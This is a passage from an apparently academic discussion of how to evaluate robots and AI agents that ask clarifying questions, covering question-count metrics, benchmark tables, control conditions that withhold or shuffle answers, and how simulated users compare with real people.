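Something similar may have happened in SAIN. With unlimited route and yes/no questions, the robot succeeded in 127 tasks, up from 58 without dialogue. But the number of tasks in which it stopped without ever coming within three metres of the target also rose, from 106 to 191. With answers, the robot was more likely to stop, rightly or wrongly, instead of searching until it ran out of time, as it often did without them.

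Measuring the probability of the true goal would reveal the error of the robot that missed "not", but it can overstate how useful an exchange was. If the person wants C and says only "blue", the probability of C doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but the robot still fetches B, which now has a probability of 0.6. This measure also requires knowing the true goal, so it works in tests but not in everyday use.

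Counting questions can reward a robot for staying silent. Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy*, tested questioners without any navigation. The program gets a description of an object and sees a series of pictures, mostly of similar objects, with the right one last. For each picture, it has to decide whether this is the target, and it can ask an oracle first. The series ends at the first wrong decision:

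| Questioner | Right decisions (%) | Series with no mistakes (%) | Questions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.5 | 0.3 | 2.74 |
| Taioli's method | 30.3 | 19.9 | 1.15 |
| Light-CoNav, trained for this task | 45.1 | 33.2 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3 | 89.4 | 0.96 |

The first model asked the most questions and did worst. Light-CoNav asked few questions, but its average obscures how poorly it handled short descriptions. It made 68% of decisions correctly when given a detailed description, such as the bed's colour, pattern and surroundings, but only 6% when the description was just "bed", compared with 42% for Taioli's method. Zorzi and colleagues found that Light-CoNav tended to decide at once when it most needed to ask, which partly explains its low number of questions.

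Scoring the dialogue separately also reveals differences that navigation results can obscure. When the robot had to find the object in a simulated home with unfamiliar kinds of objects, Light-CoNav succeeded in 9.6% of 459 tasks and Taioli's method in 7.8%, a difference of eight successes. That gap is far less clear than the one in the picture test.

People can rate a clarification question without anyone answering it, so ratings don't measure whether the robot used the answer. The questionnaire in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) covers whether a question fits the image, reflects what the user may have meant and names something specific. A person could give "Is it the blue mug?" full marks even if the robot then ignored their reply.

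### Isolating the effect of the answer

Comparing a robot that can ask questions with one that can't doesn't show that the answer made the difference. The robot might instead benefit from the pause, from the extra text in its input or from an object named in the question. Three controls can separate these effects.

In the first, the robot asks as usual but the researchers withhold the answer. In the second, they shuffle the answers, so the robot receives a reply given to the same question in another task. This changes only the information in the reply, not its length or style. In the third, they put the same answer in the original instruction, so the robot has the information without asking.

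The mugs show what results to expect. Suppose that the robot asks "Where is it?" and then fetches the likeliest mug. The table gives its chance of success if it uses the reply, and if it ignores replies but still reads its instructions:

| What the robot receives | Uses replies | Ignores replies |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| No answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| An answer from another task | 0.32 | 0.40 |
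| The true answer in the instruction | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The robot's chance of success is 0.32 when the replies are unrelated to the mug the person wants. It hears "counter" 40% of the time and fetches A, "table" 50% of the time and fetches B, and "sink" 10% of the time and fetches D, so it succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.32. A robot that uses replies should therefore do worse with false answers than with no answer, and a robot whose score doesn't change probably isn't using the replies.

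The last row separates a robot that can't use the information from one that can use it, but not in a dialogue. It also shows what the robot gains by choosing its own questions. If the same facts help just as much when the instruction includes them, the benefit comes from the facts, and the robot contributes by finding out which ones the person needs to supply.

Shuffling replies between tasks can make the control too weak, because some replies will still be right by chance. If half of the mugs are blue, a reply about colour from another task will be right about half the time. Researchers could avoid this by choosing only replies that are false for the current task. They should also use the same tasks and starting positions in every condition, and count the tasks in which the outcome changed.

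Some earlier experiments cover part of this table. DialFRED withheld some answers in one test and supplied every answer at the start in another. SAIN comes close to testing ignored answers. When Cao and colleagues removed the stronger bonus for the chosen path, the robot asked slightly more questions, 4.75 per task instead of 4.58, but its success rate fell from 25.4% to 19.0%. This drop is 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that the gain depended on using the directions and not just asking for them.

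### Oracles compared with people

Two teams working on robot navigation have each tested a system with both an oracle and real people. Taioli's team had 20 volunteers answer the robot's questions and found no statistical difference from the simulated user. Zorzi and colleagues had people answer Gemini 3 Flash's questions in the picture test and got similar results. With the most detailed descriptions, for example, the model made the right decision 96% of the time with the oracles and 94% with people. People took 4 to 15 seconds to reply, and the oracle took about 2.

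In both studies, people could look at a picture of the target while they answered. Taioli's volunteers also had technical backgrounds and were told to answer truthfully. This setup removes most reasons to expect people to differ from an oracle, since nobody had to remember where an object was or decide whether a question was worth answering. The results support using an oracle in place of an attentive person who can see the object, which is useful for comparing systems quickly. They don't cover people who answer from memory, such as someone who left the blue mug somewhere yesterday.

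Larger comparisons with software agents did find differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than the people. They gave more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. A robot tested with users like these would need to ask less and would seldom face an annoyed or incomplete reply.

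In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shop tasks. Changing the language model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated score wouldn't correct it. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

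*AppWorld-UL* rates its own simulated user more favourably. Its researchers checked 312 replies by hand, asking whether a person with the same information would have answered similarly, and rejected only four. But replies that are reasonable individually can still be too uniform as a group. If every simulated user says "the large blue one", the robot never encounters a person who says "my usual one".

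The navigation studies and the software studies probably differ because of what people had to do. Describing a picture on the screen leaves little room for variation, whereas explaining a problem to a shop involves deciding what to mention and when. A household robot will encounter both situations. To test the harder one, researchers could have people choose a mug, put it down somewhere and do something else for an hour, then answer the robot's questions from another room without a picture.
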